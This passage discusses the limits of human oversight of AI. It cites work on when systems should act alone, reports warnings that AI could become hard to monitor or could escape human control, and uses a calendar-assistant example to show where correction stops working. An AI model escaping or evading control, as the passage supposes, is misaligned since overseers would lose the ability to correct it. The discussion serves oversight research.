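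People also have limited time to supervise AI systems. *The Oversight Game* studies when a system should act alone and when people should oversee it, without inferring people's preferences. This is a sensible use of people's time, but it works only if they can judge the decisions that reach them. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI warns that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI development as AI systems do more of it. InfoCom describes a proposal in which Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

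When an assistant does a narrow task and its actions can be undone, correction can replace much of the evidence about what a person values, provided that someone has tested how well she notices mistakes. A developer could then give the calendar assistant new powers one at a time, testing again before adding each one. But the woman can't check a thirty-year plan in a few minutes, as she can a proposed week, and many of the plan's mistakes would become visible only when it was too late to correct them.
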